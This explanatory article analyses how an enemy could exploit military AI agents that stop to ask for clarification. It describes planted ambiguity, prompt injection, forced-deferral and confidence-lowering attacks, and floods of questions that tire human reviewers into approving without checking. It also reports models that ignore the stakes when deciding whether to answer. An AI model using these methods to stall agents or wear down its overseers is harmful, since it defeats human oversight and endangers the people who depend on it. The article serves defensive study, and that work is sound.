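# How an enemy can exploit military AI agents that stop to ask for clarification

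## How a military AI agent asks for clarification and refers decisions upward

An AI agent is a software system that plans and takes actions through tools, as well as writing text. It is built on a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Armed forces have begun to use such agents, and some of their work starts with an order. When an order is unclear, as orders often are, the agent can guess, or it can stop and send a clarification question, which asks a person which of several actions the order calls for. Asking prevents some mistakes, but an enemy can exploit it, because the agent waits for a reply and then acts on that reply.

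A language model on its own only turns text into more text. According to Nichols (2026) in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, developers turn a model into an agent by adding tools, memory and planning loops. A tool might be a supply database, a route planner or a messaging system. In the loop, the model receives information about the situation and picks an action, other software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as new input.

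### What armed forces use and are building

The best documented deployment is GenAI.mil, a portal to commercial language models that the US Defense Department opened in December 2025 to help with back-office functions and other tasks. An official quoted in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026) said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used it by late September 2026, and that about half a million used it nearly every day. A day later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a higher number from another briefing. The two figures conflict unless the officials counted different things. The portal's first models came from Google's Gemini family. *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) covered the expansion that followed at the end of August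 2026.

The portal also has agents, which matter more here than chatbots that answer office questions. Harper reports that staff had used the portal to build 100,000 agents by the spring of 2026, and the department plans to put the newest commercial models on its secret and top-secret networks as well.

Army Cyber Command, which runs the US Army's cyber operations, has a programme much closer to combat, called ECHOTRIBBLE. Biddle (2026), in *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies*, calls the programme nascent and describes documents in which the command asks contractors for agents that can find their own way through an adversary's systems and "neutralize" targets there. The next day, Stanciuc (2026), in *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE*, reported that the Army had chosen a bid. The Army is also training other agents for specialised cyber jobs, and TechRadar's *US Army trains AI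 agents for cyber missions* (August 2026) reports that human commanders still decide which operational risks the agents may handle. This arrangement only works if an agent can recognise a decision it isn't authorised to make and refer it to a person.

There is less public information about the battlefield itself. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) makes the broadest claim, that companies and armed forces are building, testing or selling language-model agents that combine sensor data and help manage a battle. It gives the example of a commander who says that a hostage may be on one of several trucks and tells the agent to work out which. Freestone's *AI and the Limits of Natural Language for Command*, a paper from the Australian Army's research centre, reports that soldiers in Ukraine have typed questions into a mobile app from the software company Palantir and received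 information that a language model had selected. The same Palantir platform lets its users build agents.

### Commander's intent, and why orders leave gaps

Western armies intentionally leave some details out of their orders. The US Army's manual on command, *Mission Command* (2019), tells commanders to issue mission orders, which state the result to achieve and leave the method to the subordinate. The central part of such an order is the commander's intent, a short statement of the operation's purpose and of the situation that should exist when the operation ends. It should let subordinates act without further orders when the plan breaks down. The manual warns that an intent longer than a brief paragraph is probably too long. In a comparison of Western doctrines, *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) notes that Australian doctrine calls mission command impossible without the commander's intent.

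So the gaps are deliberate. A commander leaves things out and trusts the subordinate to fill them in from training and shared experience.

That trust is harder to place in a machine, and Freestone explains why by comparing ordinary language with programming languages. In a programming language, each expression has one meaning, and the programmer must specify everything the computer needs. Ordinary language uses the same words for different things and relies on context to make the meaning clear. For example, "the", "here" and "now" refer to whatever the speakers have in mind. Over the centuries, armies have reduced this ambiguity with standard vocabulary, fixed formats for orders, and readback, in which the receiver repeats the message to the sender. Even so, a vague order sent the Light Brigade to its destruction in the Crimean War. Orders also leave some intentions unstated, such as that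 the unit should avoid taking casualties.

In a simple hypothetical case, the commander of a brigade, a formation of a few thousand soldiers, tells its supply agent to send an ammunition convoy over the river "once the crossing is secure". There are two crossings, north and south. Everyone who attended the morning briefing knows which one the commander means, but the agent did not attend. The word "secure" is also ambiguous, since it could mean that friendly troops hold both banks or that enemy artillery can no longer reach the bridge.

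However capable a model is, it still has to ask for facts that only the user knows. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) makes this point with a civilian assistant that has to book "a flight to London" without a budget or a departure time.

Writers disagree about how commanders should use military agents. Nichols wants commanders to direct agents by intent, as they direct people, and argues that agents can learn to understand it. The evidence comes from a hobby project, a set of agents that Nichols runs on home computers to hunt for underpriced graphics cards. Freestone recommends keeping agents away from any task that involves high trust or autonomous decisions, but argues more from the nature of language than from trials of agents. Neither argument settles how much unstated background an agent can share with a commander. Clarification questions let the commander keep giving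 short orders despite that uncertainty, because the agent can ask for missing information when its background knowledge runs out.

Under the US Army manual, human subordinates in this situation should contact the commander if time permits. If they cannot reach the commander, or an opportunity is slipping away, they must depart from their orders and act within the commander's intent. If they are unsure whether to call or act, they should act. The manual lists river crossings among the operations that need tight central control, because many units must coordinate in a short time, though subordinates should still use their initiative there when an order stops making sense. A supply agent therefore has good reason to ask about the crossing. But designers who make an agent stop at every doubt reverse the manual's preference for action, and the resulting delays benefit the enemy.

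### One exchange from order to action

The exchange between the supply agent and its headquarters runs through seven steps.

1. The order arrives over a radio or data link, as text or as speech that software transcribes. Software should first check that the order comes from the sender it names and that nobody has altered it on the way. That check is authentication.

2. The agent interprets the order. It compares the words with everything it can read: the operation plan, the map, unit positions, scouts' reports. Most of this material points north, where engineers have finished a bridge. One report, though, places the battalion that needs the ammunition nearer the south crossing. The agent ends up with a leading reading, north, and a rival.

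3. The agent acts or asks. If it asks, the best question is short and closed: "North crossing or south crossing?" Dong and colleagues limit their agents to yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions to keep the computation manageable. Closed questions have the further advantage that a tired officer can answer them with one word.

4. The question travels to headquarters and waits there, in a queue with reports, requests and the questions of other agents. Meanwhile the trucks stand loaded.

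5. A person answers. The brigade's logistics officer sees the question first and may simply know the answer. If the choice of crossing belongs to someone else, the officer passes it to the commander. This is escalation, the passing of a decision up to a person with more authority; the word does not refer here to the intensifying of a conflict. An agent can also escalate when nothing is ambiguous, because a perfectly clear order would take it beyond what its commander allows it to decide.

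6. Software reads the answer. It checks the sender again and turns the reply into something that the agent's tools accept, such as the entry "north" in a form. If the officer wrote "the northern one, after Second Battalion calls in", the form may have no place for the condition. Freestone sees this risk wherever an agent has to squeeze a loose command into the fixed categories of another program: the commander's intent can get lost in translation.

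7. The agent acts and releases the convoy. If no valid answer has arrived in time, it does whatever its designers laid down for that case. This is its fallback, and it might be to keep waiting, to pull the trucks back, or to go with the leading reading after all.

The clarification channel is everything the question and its answer pass through: the agent, the link, the queue, the person who answers and the software that reads the answer. A fault in any of them can send the convoy to the wrong place or leave it stopped.

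### When the agent should ask

Questions cost time, so the agent needs a rule for when one is worth sending. Let p be the probability that the leading reading is right, L the loss if the agent acts on that reading and it is wrong, and d the cost of the delay that a question causes, with L and d on the same scale. An agent that acts at once loses L with probability 1 − p, so its expected loss is (1 − p)L. An agent that asks pays d for certain and then, with the answer in hand, takes the right crossing. Asking is the better choice when

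(1 − p)L > d, which is the same as p < 1 − d/L.

Suppose sending the convoy to the wrong crossing is a loss of 100 and the delay is a loss of 10. The agent should then ask whenever p is below 0.90. If it is 97 per cent sure of the north crossing, the expected loss from acting at once is only 3, so it should go. At 80 per cent, the expected loss rises to 20, so it should ask.

The threshold depends on the stakes. If L rises to 1,000, the agent asks unless it is at least 99 per cent sure. If L is back at 100 but d rises to 40 because the battalion is nearly out of ammunition, the threshold falls to 60 per cent. The more harm a mistake would do, the less doubt it takes to make the agent stop and ask. This is sensible when doubts arise by accident, but an enemy who can create doubts can exploit it.

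The inequality is a special case of the value of information, an old idea in decision theory that measures how much better the agent expects to do after hearing an answer than by acting now. Dong and colleagues have a language model estimate this value for each question it might ask, subtract a penalty for asking, and send the best question only if the result is positive. They tested the method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping, where it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, used a similar rule for planning household tasks. Their agent satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of users' preferences, while an agent specially trained to ask questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions.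 They also found that asking often gains nothing if the user can easily correct the agent afterwards. The supply agent cannot rely on later correction, because nobody can easily correct a convoy that has driven up to an undefended riverbank. All of these tests were civilian, and in much of the work a language model played the user.

A question has value only if the answer could change the plan. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) measures this with a benchmark that poses each decision as an optimisation problem, hides some of the facts, and uses a solver to compute exactly how much each hidden fact could alter the best plan. Some of the hidden facts are controls that don't affect the plan. For the supply agent, the state of the road beyond the north bridge would be a control if the trucks could manage it either way, but the commander's intended crossing would affect the plan.

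The agents that developers ship follow the rule only loosely. The value of p usually comes from the model's own report. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), for instance, the agent rates its uncertainty about each action with a set of numbers between 0 and 1. A common design then has the agent ask whenever its stated confidence is below a fixed threshold, which Dong and colleagues call brittle because someone has to retune it for each task and each penalty for asking. *LHAW* (2026), a study of long tasks with missing details, concludes that current agents lack robust ways to notice missing information or to weigh a question against the interruption. Coding agents that decide for themselves whether to ask often miss necessary questions, according to *CONTRA* (2026), which proposes gathering many candidate questions first and then discarding those that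 do not matter. More reasoning alone does not solve the problem, since ordinary agents asked for fewer clarifications when Nguyen-Hien and colleagues raised their reasoning effort. A military agent may therefore ask too little in normal conditions, and nobody has published figures for one under attack.

The derivation of the rule also relies on two unstated assumptions. It assumes that an answer arrives, because the agent has "the answer in hand" after incurring d, and that the answer is genuine, because the agent then "takes the right crossing". Nguyen-Hien and colleagues state the first assumption explicitly by modelling a user who replies to every question. Dong and colleagues have the agent average over the answers it might receive, without including the possibility of no answer. Assuming a reply is reasonable when the user is a shopper at a keyboard.

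The assumption that the answer is genuine can be loosened a little. *CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026), a study of personal assistants that remember their users, lets the answer be wrong with probability ε and proves that asking is still better than not asking as long as the penalty for asking plus ε is smaller than the error rate of the best decision made without asking. For the convoy, the penalty is d/L, or 0.10, and the error rate without asking is 1 − p. If one answer in twenty is wrong, the agent should ask only when p is below 0.85. The proof covers errors that are random and equally likely in both directions, such as a slip of the finger, so it does not cover an enemy who forges an answer and chooses which way it is wrong.

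### Where an enemy can reach the exchange

A conventional program keeps its instructions separate from its data, but a language model receives both as text in the same input. This weakness allows prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads so that the model treats them as instructions from its user. Freestone distinguishes a direct form, in which the attacker types into the model's input, from an indirect form, in which the attacker leaves the text on a web page or in a document that the model will fetch later. The indirect form matters more for the supply agent because the enemy needs access only to something the agent reads, not to the agent itself.

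Planted ambiguity is false or conflicting information that an enemy supplies to make an order seem unclear. It can do harm without containing a hidden instruction. For example, a forged scout's report that the south crossing is open could make it harder to tell which crossing an order means, but a filter that searches for hidden commands would find none in the report. Hossain and colleagues assume roughly this sort of attacker in their civilian setting, one who controls a single document or data source, knows how the defence works, and writes plausible sentences that do not stand out.

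Biddle, Harper, Nichols and Freestone report no case of an enemy exploiting a military agent's questions. This is weak evidence of safety, because the programmes are young and an army that lost a convoy this way would have every reason to keep it secret. The table below is therefore based on the steps of the exchange rather than on recorded attacks.

| What the enemy might do | Steps it touches | What it could mean for the convoy |
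|---|---|---|
| Plant information in reports | Interpreting the order; deciding whether to ask; the person's answer, if that person reads the same reports | A false report about the south crossing makes a clear order look unclear |
| Jam: block a radio link with interference | Arrival of the order; travel of the question and of the answer | The trucks wait for a reply that cannot get through |
| Listen to the link | Travel of the question and of the answer | The enemy learns that a loaded convoy is waiting, and perhaps where it will cross |
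| Replay: record a genuine message and send it again later | Arrival of the order; reading the answer | Yesterday's "north" arrives as the answer to today's question |
| Impersonate the commander or the agent (spoofing) | Arrival of the order; the person's answer; reading the answer | A message in the commander's name sends the trucks south |
| Capture equipment | Any step that runs on the captured device | A radio that still holds its secret keys sends messages that pass the checks |

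## How planted ambiguity makes an agent stop

At first, the supply agent in the convoy example estimates a 0.95 probability that the commander means the north crossing. Acting at once has an expected loss of 5, less than the loss of 10 from asking, so the trucks can leave. Then the agent reads a forged report that friendly troops have secured the south crossing, and its estimate for north falls to 0.85. It still considers north much more likely, but the expected loss from acting is now 15, so it holds the convoy and asks.

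The enemy only had to push p below 0.90, the threshold below which the agent asks for clarification. It did not have to convince the agent that the commander meant south.

### Why doubt is cheaper to create than belief

Making the agent ask takes much weaker evidence than making it send the trucks south without asking. A probability of 0.95 for north means odds of 19 to 1. A report's strength is the probability of receiving it if the commander meant south, divided by the probability of receiving it if the commander meant north. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the agent divides its odds by that strength. The threshold of 0.90 means odds of 9 to 1, so a report with a strength of just over 2 is enough to make the agent ask. To make it send the trucks south without asking, the enemy would have to bring the probability of north below 0.10, which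 takes a strength of more than 171.

When higher stakes call for a more cautious threshold, the agent becomes much harder to mislead but no harder to stall. If the threshold is 99 per cent and the agent starts from 99.5 per cent, it still takes a strength of only about 2 to make it ask, but nearly 20,000 to send it south without asking.

Language models follow Bayes' rule only roughly, so experiments are needed too. The closest ones use retrieval-augmented generation, a civilian technique in which software searches a collection of documents and gives a model the best matches to answer from. In *Machine Against the RAG*, Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024) added a single document to such a collection and counted how many questions the system stopped answering. They call this jamming, though it does not involve radio. They tested six small open models on samples from two public datasets.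 Documents without hidden instructions blocked between 28 and 73 per cent of the questions the system had previously answered, even though most of the other material it retrieved was genuine.

*Beyond Explicit Refusals* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack closer to planted ambiguity. It used documents that made civilian question-answering systems give fluent replies that cited nonexistent conflicts or ambiguities and never settled on an answer. The attack success rate was above 79 per cent, and fewer than 15 per cent of the replies were open refusals.

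A false belief can also be easy to plant. In *DenialRAG*, Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026) used one document to steer similar systems to a wrong answer chosen by the attacker, though success depended strongly on the model. The odds calculation therefore describes an agent that weighs evidence sensibly, and a worse one might be as easy to mislead as to stall. Even then, as Shafran and colleagues point out, stalling has an advantage for the enemy because a refusal to answer, unlike a wrong answer, contains nothing to check against the facts.

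### Reports, sensors and damaged orders

Conflicting reports are the simplest form of planted ambiguity. The enemy leaves the order intact but changes the background information the agent uses to interpret it. The forged report about the south crossing is an example. To write it, the enemy needs some idea of the brigade's plans.

False sensor data changes the same background, but it reaches the agent as a measurement. A false position signal could place the battalion near the south crossing, and designers may have told the agent to trust a position signal more than a scout's word. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways on US military software that recommends targets and courses of action, lists spoofed sensor data among the ways an adversary could make such software misjudge a situation. The memo's main concern is wrong targets, but the same false data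 could halt an agent that asks when it is unsure.

Garbled and duplicated orders damage the instruction itself. Interference might destroy the word "north", or the agent might receive two versions of the order that name different crossings, with no way to tell which is current. The enemy can cause either problem without knowing anything about the plan. Authentication prevents a mistake by letting software reject an altered order, but the agent then has no usable order and must pause to ask for it again.

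### Attacks on the decision to hand over

Machine-learning researchers study a similar decision under the name "learning to defer". A component called the rejector assigns each case either to a main model or to one of several experts, who may be people or other models. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2025) defines two attacks on the rejector. Let x be the input, r(x) the decision-maker that the rejector picks, and j* the best decision-maker for that input. The attacker may replace x with an altered input x′ within a fixed distance of x.

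- In an untargeted attack, the attacker looks for an x′ such that r(x′) ≠ j*. The case then goes to a less suitable decision-maker, and it does not matter which. To find x′, the attacker maximises the rejector's total loss over all the possible assignments.
- In a targeted attack, the attacker first chooses a decision-maker t and then looks for an x′ such that r(x′) = t. To find x′, the attacker minimises the loss for assigning the case to t.

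Forcing the supply agent to ask is a targeted attack in which t is the person at headquarters.

The proposed defence, called SARD, changes the loss used to train the rejector. The new loss adds the usual penalty for assigning a case badly to a measure of how far the rejector's scores can move when an attacker alters the input within the limit. Montreuil and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about the rejector, bringing this training loss close to its minimum also brings the worst-case loss from bad assignments close to its minimum. They then compared SARD with earlier methods on three civilian tasks.

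| Task and measure | Method | No attack | Untargeted attack | Most damaging targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images (accuracy, per cent) | Earlier method | 72.8 | 17.2 | 13.4 |
| | SARD | 67.0 | 49.8 | 62.1 |
| Predicting house prices (error, lower is better) | Earlier method | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| | SARD | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Finding objects in photographs (precision score, higher is better) | Earlier method | 44.4 | 9.7 | 17.4 |
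| | SARD | 43.9 | 39.0 | 39.5 |

SARD loses 5.8 points of accuracy on ordinary images but keeps most of its performance under attack. That would be a good tradeoff for an army, but two of the assumptions don't fit the convoy well. The first is that the attacker can make only limited changes, which is reasonable for someone adjusting pixels, but someone forging a report can write anything plausible. The experiments also assume that the attack doesn't change the experts' answers, but the logistics officer who receives the agent's question may have read the same forged report.

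A newer experiment tests a rule much like the convoy's threshold. In a model cascade, a cheap model tries each question first and passes it to a stronger model if its confidence is below a fixed number. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Forced Deferral*, added a border pattern to images to lower that confidence. In one test, the average probability the cheap model assigned to its own answer fell from 0.87 to 0.04. At most settings, nearly every question then went to the stronger model, including at those where the operator had meant to hand over only a small share. Compressing the images, adding noise or reducing the number of colours did not restore normal behaviour.

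The attackers designed the pattern without knowing the threshold or how the system measured confidence, but they needed access to the inner workings of the cheap model or a closely related one. If an army builds its agents on a freely downloadable model, an enemy can download the same model and practise the attack on it.

The attack also raised the cascade's accuracy, because the stronger model gives better answers. Anyone who judged the system only by its answers would have seen an improvement. A forced question about the convoy could look just as harmless. If the commander confirms north and the trucks take the right crossing, the delay is the only sign of the attack.

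### Attacks on stated confidence

Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, tried to lower the confidence that language models state, which is the usual source of p. They used civilian benchmarks that included medical and general-knowledge questions. They tested mainly Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5-turbo, and repeated some tests on the stronger Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o. Some attacks changed the wording of the input, and others added text to the model's standing instructions.

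The largest fall in average confidence was about 30 percentage points. Where rewording a question worked, it lowered confidence by about 20 points, but the share of cases where it worked ranged from under 5 per cent to 85 per cent, depending on the model and how it was asked for its confidence. With GPT-4o, the attacks worked on 38 to 47 per cent of the questions and lowered confidence on those by 11 or 12 points. A fall of that size would take the supply agent from 0.95 to 0.83 or 0.84, about as far as the forged report does. The attacks often changed the model's answer too, so an enemy who wants only a pause might accidentally cause a wrong decision.

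Changes not aimed at lowering confidence had much less effect. Text that other researchers had altered to cause wrong answers lowered confidence by 5 per cent at most. Deleting most of the words in a question changed average confidence by less than 15 points. An attacker who wants a large drop has to measure the model's confidence repeatedly while adjusting the text, which an enemy can seldom do with an army's own agent. A similar commercial model might serve as a substitute.

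Obadinma and Zhu also tested defences. Paraphrasing the prompt or changing it at random did little to weaken the attack, and both also shifted the model's confidence on harmless prompts. An agent with either defence might ask needless questions, or fail to ask necessary ones, even when it isn't under attack. Two filters, one of which looks for improbable text, let most attacks through.

### Whether higher stakes make a model more careful

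In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (January 2026), Wang, Zhou and colleagues tested whether language models need more certainty to answer as the possible loss grows, as the rule for asking requires. In their test framework, RiskEval, a model gains 1 point for a correct answer, loses λ points for a wrong one, and gets 0 for declining to answer. Its best policy is to answer only when its confidence is at least λ/(1 + λ).

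This is the convoy rule with different symbols. Declining scores 1 point less than a correct answer and a wrong answer scores 1 + λ less, so d = 1 and L = 1 + λ. With a penalty λ of 0.1, the model should answer whenever its confidence is above about 9 per cent, but with a penalty of 100 it should answer only if its confidence is at least 99 per cent.

The researchers told each model the penalty and gave it questions that ranged from school arithmetic to very hard academic problems. They mainly compared ten model versions, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2. As the penalty rose from 0.1 to 100, the models barely changed their stated confidence or their decisions about whether to answer. They kept answering nearly every question, and their scores on the harder ones collapsed. Explicitly telling the models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

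Scores improved when software outside the model made the decision by comparing the model's stated confidence with the correct threshold. On the hardest question set, with penalties of 10 or more, this raised GPT-5-nano's average score, adjusted for penalty size, from −0.69 to almost zero.

The result suggests that an agent told to "ask more when the stakes are high" may not do so. An agent that ignores this instruction might release a convoy carrying the brigade's last ammunition as readily as one carrying spare tyres. It would also be hard to stall, because planted doubt has little effect on a model that almost never declines. However, declining to answer a test question differs from asking a commander, and newer or larger models may adjust better.

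Putting the threshold in outside software makes the agent respond to the stakes, but also makes it predictable. An enemy who can lower p below the threshold knows the trucks will stop. Designers should probably accept this, since in the convoy example the wrong crossing is ten times as bad as a delay. They then have to protect the reports and sensor readings that determine p as carefully as the order itself.

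### When a forced pause is expensive

A single forced question may gain the enemy very little. Without the forged report, the agent would have acted with an expected loss of 5, from the 5 per cent chance that north was a misreading. With the report, the agent loses 10 by asking, but a correct answer removes that chance of error, so the net damage is only 5. If the commander meant south, the question prevents the brigade from making a mistake.

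This calculation depends on the harm from delay, which the enemy may be able to estimate better than the agent can. Suppose enemy artillery has found the road where the trucks are waiting. The true harm from delay might then be 60 while the agent still assumes 10, and the net damage rises to 55. With the correct figure, the agent's threshold would fall to 0.40 and it would drive on. River crossings can also be scheduled, so a convoy that misses its slot may hold up the units behind it, and an agent that counts only its own trucks will underestimate the harm.

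The damage also grows when many agents read the same material. Suppose thirty supply agents run the same model with the same threshold and must all choose between the two crossings. One false sentence in a shared intelligence summary could push all of them below the 0.90 threshold within a minute. At a net damage of 5 each, the total is 150, which is more than the damage from sending one convoy to the wrong crossing. This total doesn't include the further delay when thirty questions reach the same few officers.

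Using different models would help against some attacks. Shafran and colleagues tuned documents to block one small open model, then tried them on another. There, the documents blocked at most 19 per cent of the questions, and usually fewer than 10 per cent. But the fluent documents of Zhang and colleagues also worked on other families of models, including commercial ones. A believable lie doesn't need to be tuned to a particular model, because it can mislead anyone who reads it, including the staff.

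One blocking document does not necessarily stop everything. In tests by Shafran and colleagues, the search software never retrieved a blocking document for an unrelated question. The agents most at risk are those that face the same choice at the same time, as supply agents do before a river crossing. Agents that share software can also be stopped together. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *From Shield to Target* that one malicious document could tie up a safety-checking service used by several civilian agents and so stall them all.

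### What a defender can watch

A rise in the number of questions is weak evidence of an attack, because war produces plenty of real ambiguity. A new offensive or a destroyed bridge makes many agents uncertain at once, so their questions arrive in clusters. If questions arrived independently, a headquarters that averages four an hour would receive twelve or more in fewer than one hour in a thousand. Clustering makes such hours more common, so an alarm based on the count alone would go off whenever the fighting intensified.

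Even a fairly accurate alarm gives mostly false warnings if attacks are rare. If planted ambiguity causes 20 out of every 1,000 questions, an alarm that detects 90 per cent of these but also flags 10 per cent of ordinary questions will flag 18 planted cases and 98 ordinary ones. About 84 per cent of its warnings will be false, and staff may start to ignore it. Zhang and colleagues expect a similar problem in civilian systems, where users are likely to blame an evasive answer on gaps in the documents and so discover the attack late.

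Tracing each question to its source is more useful. Software can record what an agent read before it asked, then recalculate p with each item left out in turn. If p returns to 0.95 without the report on the south crossing and barely changes when any other item is left out, that report caused the question. Because stated confidence is unstable, the software should repeat the calculation several times. It can then compare results across agents. If 26 of 30 questions depend on one report, an officer should check that report before answering any of them. Even if the report is genuine, confirming it may settle all 26 questions.

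An enemy who expects this could spread the false information over several reports, so that removing any one changes little. Grouping the reports by origin, such as a particular scout, sensor or radio, makes this harder because the enemy then has to imitate several independent sources that agree.

The commander's answers provide a slower check. If an agent is 85 per cent sure and its confidence is accurate, about 15 answers in 100 should overturn its leading reading. If planted reports have lowered its confidence from an accurate 95 per cent to 85, only about 5 in 100 will. A long run of answers confirming the agent's leading reading could therefore indicate planted doubt, or that the agent is underconfident for ordinary reasons.

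Staff who see such a run may want to lower the agent's threshold so that it asks less often. An enemy might provoke needless questions for weeks to bring about that change. If staff lower the threshold from 0.90 to 0.70, the strength of evidence needed to send the trucks to the wrong crossing without a question falls from 171 to about 44.

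## How a flood of questions delays and degrades human answers

If a forged report makes thirty supply agents stop for clarification, they send thirty questions to headquarters, where a few people have to answer them. Even if each question is easy, together they can fill an officer's whole working day, and unrelated questions from other agents have to wait behind them.

### The officer as a queue

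Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, describes the logistics officer's workload with two numbers. The arrival rate, λ, is the average number of questions the officer receives per hour. The service rate, μ, is the average number the officer could answer in an hour of uninterrupted work. The ratio λ/μ is the utilisation, ρ, the share of the officer's time spent answering.

In the simplest model, questions arrive independently at random moments, most answers are quick but a few take much longer, and one officer deals with the questions in order of arrival. As long as λ is smaller than μ, the mean time from a question's arrival to its answer is

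T = 1/(μ − λ).

Suppose the officer can answer 20 questions an hour, or one every three minutes, and receives 15. The mean time to an answer is 12 minutes, including nine minutes of waiting. With four extra questions an hour, the mean rises to 60 minutes. With five extra, the officer has no spare time to catch up after a random surge, and the queue grows without limit.

How much a flood delays answers depends on the officer's spare capacity, so the enemy gains most when the staff are already busy. At a quiet headquarters with 5 questions an hour, the same four extra questions would lengthen the mean time to an answer from 4 minutes to about 5.5.

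A longer queue also changes when an agent ought to ask. Suppose the loss of 10 for a delay in the convoy example represents a 12-minute wait and grows in proportion to the time. The loss from an hour's wait is then 50, and the threshold for asking falls from 0.90 to 0.50. With only two crossings to choose from, an agent that knows the length of the queue should stop asking and act on the likelier reading. That saves the trucks an hour, but a false report with a strength of just over 19 can now send them to the wrong crossing, when before it took a strength of more than 171. An agent that doesn't know the length of the queue keeps asking, which makes the queue longer.

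Among other simplifications, the model assumes that questions arrive independently, when in fact they tend to come in clusters. A standard approximation for irregular arrivals multiplies the model's mean wait by (a² + s²)/2, where a is the standard deviation of the gaps between questions divided by their mean, and s is the same ratio for answering times. Both equal 1 in the simple model. If clustering raises a to 2 and s stays at 1, the mean wait at 15 questions an hour rises from nine minutes to about 22.

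Other simplifications make the model too pessimistic. The 60 minutes is a long-run average, and a queue with 19 arrivals an hour would take days to reach it, so a surge that lasts one afternoon does less harm than the model predicts.

People also work at different speeds. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) timed civilian security analysts closing tickets with the help of an AI agent. Three of them had median times of 7.6, 9.9 and 20.6 minutes per ticket, including interruptions. A real logistics officer also has other duties, and any question the officer passes up to the commander joins a second queue.

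The least realistic assumption is that μ stays fixed. An officer with a long queue can hurry.

### Why hurried answers are tempting

If the officer spends two minutes on each question instead of three, μ rises to 30 an hour, and the mean time to an answer at 19 questions an hour drops from 60 minutes to under 6. Few other changes the officer could make would help as much. A headquarters that measures only delay would count this as a success, although the officer may have saved the minute by not looking at the map.

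The quickest answer is to confirm the interpretation the agent considers most likely, which is usually right, but a question answered this way has no value. If a forged report makes the supply agent ask and the officer confirms north without checking, the brigade loses 10 to the delay and still faces an expected loss of 5 from a possible misinterpretation.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) builds this effect into a model of a person who reviews an AI agent's actions and becomes less reliable once the load passes a limit. In the simulation, more dangerous actions got through when the reviewer was sent every action than when the reviewer was sent a moderate share, and an attacker could get a malicious action approved by burying it among harmless ones. Both results follow from the assumed fatigue, which Turan did not measure in people. Evidence about real people comes from two civilian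 settings.

### Alert fatigue in security operations centres

In a security operations centre, software raises alerts about possible attacks on an organisation's computer networks, and analysts decide which ones are real. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) defines alert fatigue as occurring when at least one of three measurements exceeds what the centre can tolerate: the share of alerts left undecided, the share of harmless alerts that analysts mistake for attacks, and the accuracy that analysts lose over a shift. In one large centre whose figures the paper cites, only about one in 10,000 daily alerts related to a true attack. Analysts cope by suppressing whole categories of alerts or by skimming for those that the software rates as severe, so a skilled attacker can hide among the alerts they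 skip.

Real alert volumes far exceed what the convoy example assumes. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, recorded 15,060 alerts in one week from a single detection tool at one company, or about 90 an hour. *SherAgent* (2026) describes a centre where hundreds of high-priority alerts a day remained after software had filtered them and removed duplicates. Each took an analyst 10 to 20 minutes, so even 200 a day would take at least 33 hours of work.

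Analysts therefore ignore many alerts, though the exact share is unknown. Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026) reports on a survey of 250 professionals that found 28 per cent were ignored. Techzine's *AI does not save SOC teams from the signal-to-noise malaise* reports on a survey of 1,450 that found 63 per cent. Security vendors ran both surveys, and the wide gap suggests that respondents counted different things.

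There is less evidence on the quality of the decisions analysts do make. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 analysts at a European centre 30 minutes to judge six real cases from their own network. The analysts classified 83 per cent of the cases correctly, but they also gave the right reason in only 31 per cent. Many complained of missing information that was available in the logs or the asset database. The results show that a correct answer is weak evidence that the person checked. They can't show that haste caused the poor explanations, because the experiment had no comparison group with more time. Moosmann and colleagues also cite a dissenting 2019 study in which Kokulu and colleagues argued that false alarms had no significant effect on the work of the centres they examined.

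### How often people approve what an agent asks

Coding agents are a closer parallel, because they stop and ask a person for permission before they run a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97 per cent of these requests. Most of the commands are harmless, so a high approval rate does not by itself show carelessness.

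To test for carelessness, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one permission request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. About 17 per cent refused when it came early in a session, and about 5 per cent when it came after 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Each saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17 to 5 per cent compares different people. Quick, careless testers may also have been more likely to get through 50 requests. Even so, the early figure of 17 per cent is more worrying for a headquarters, because most people missed the command before they had much reason to be tired.

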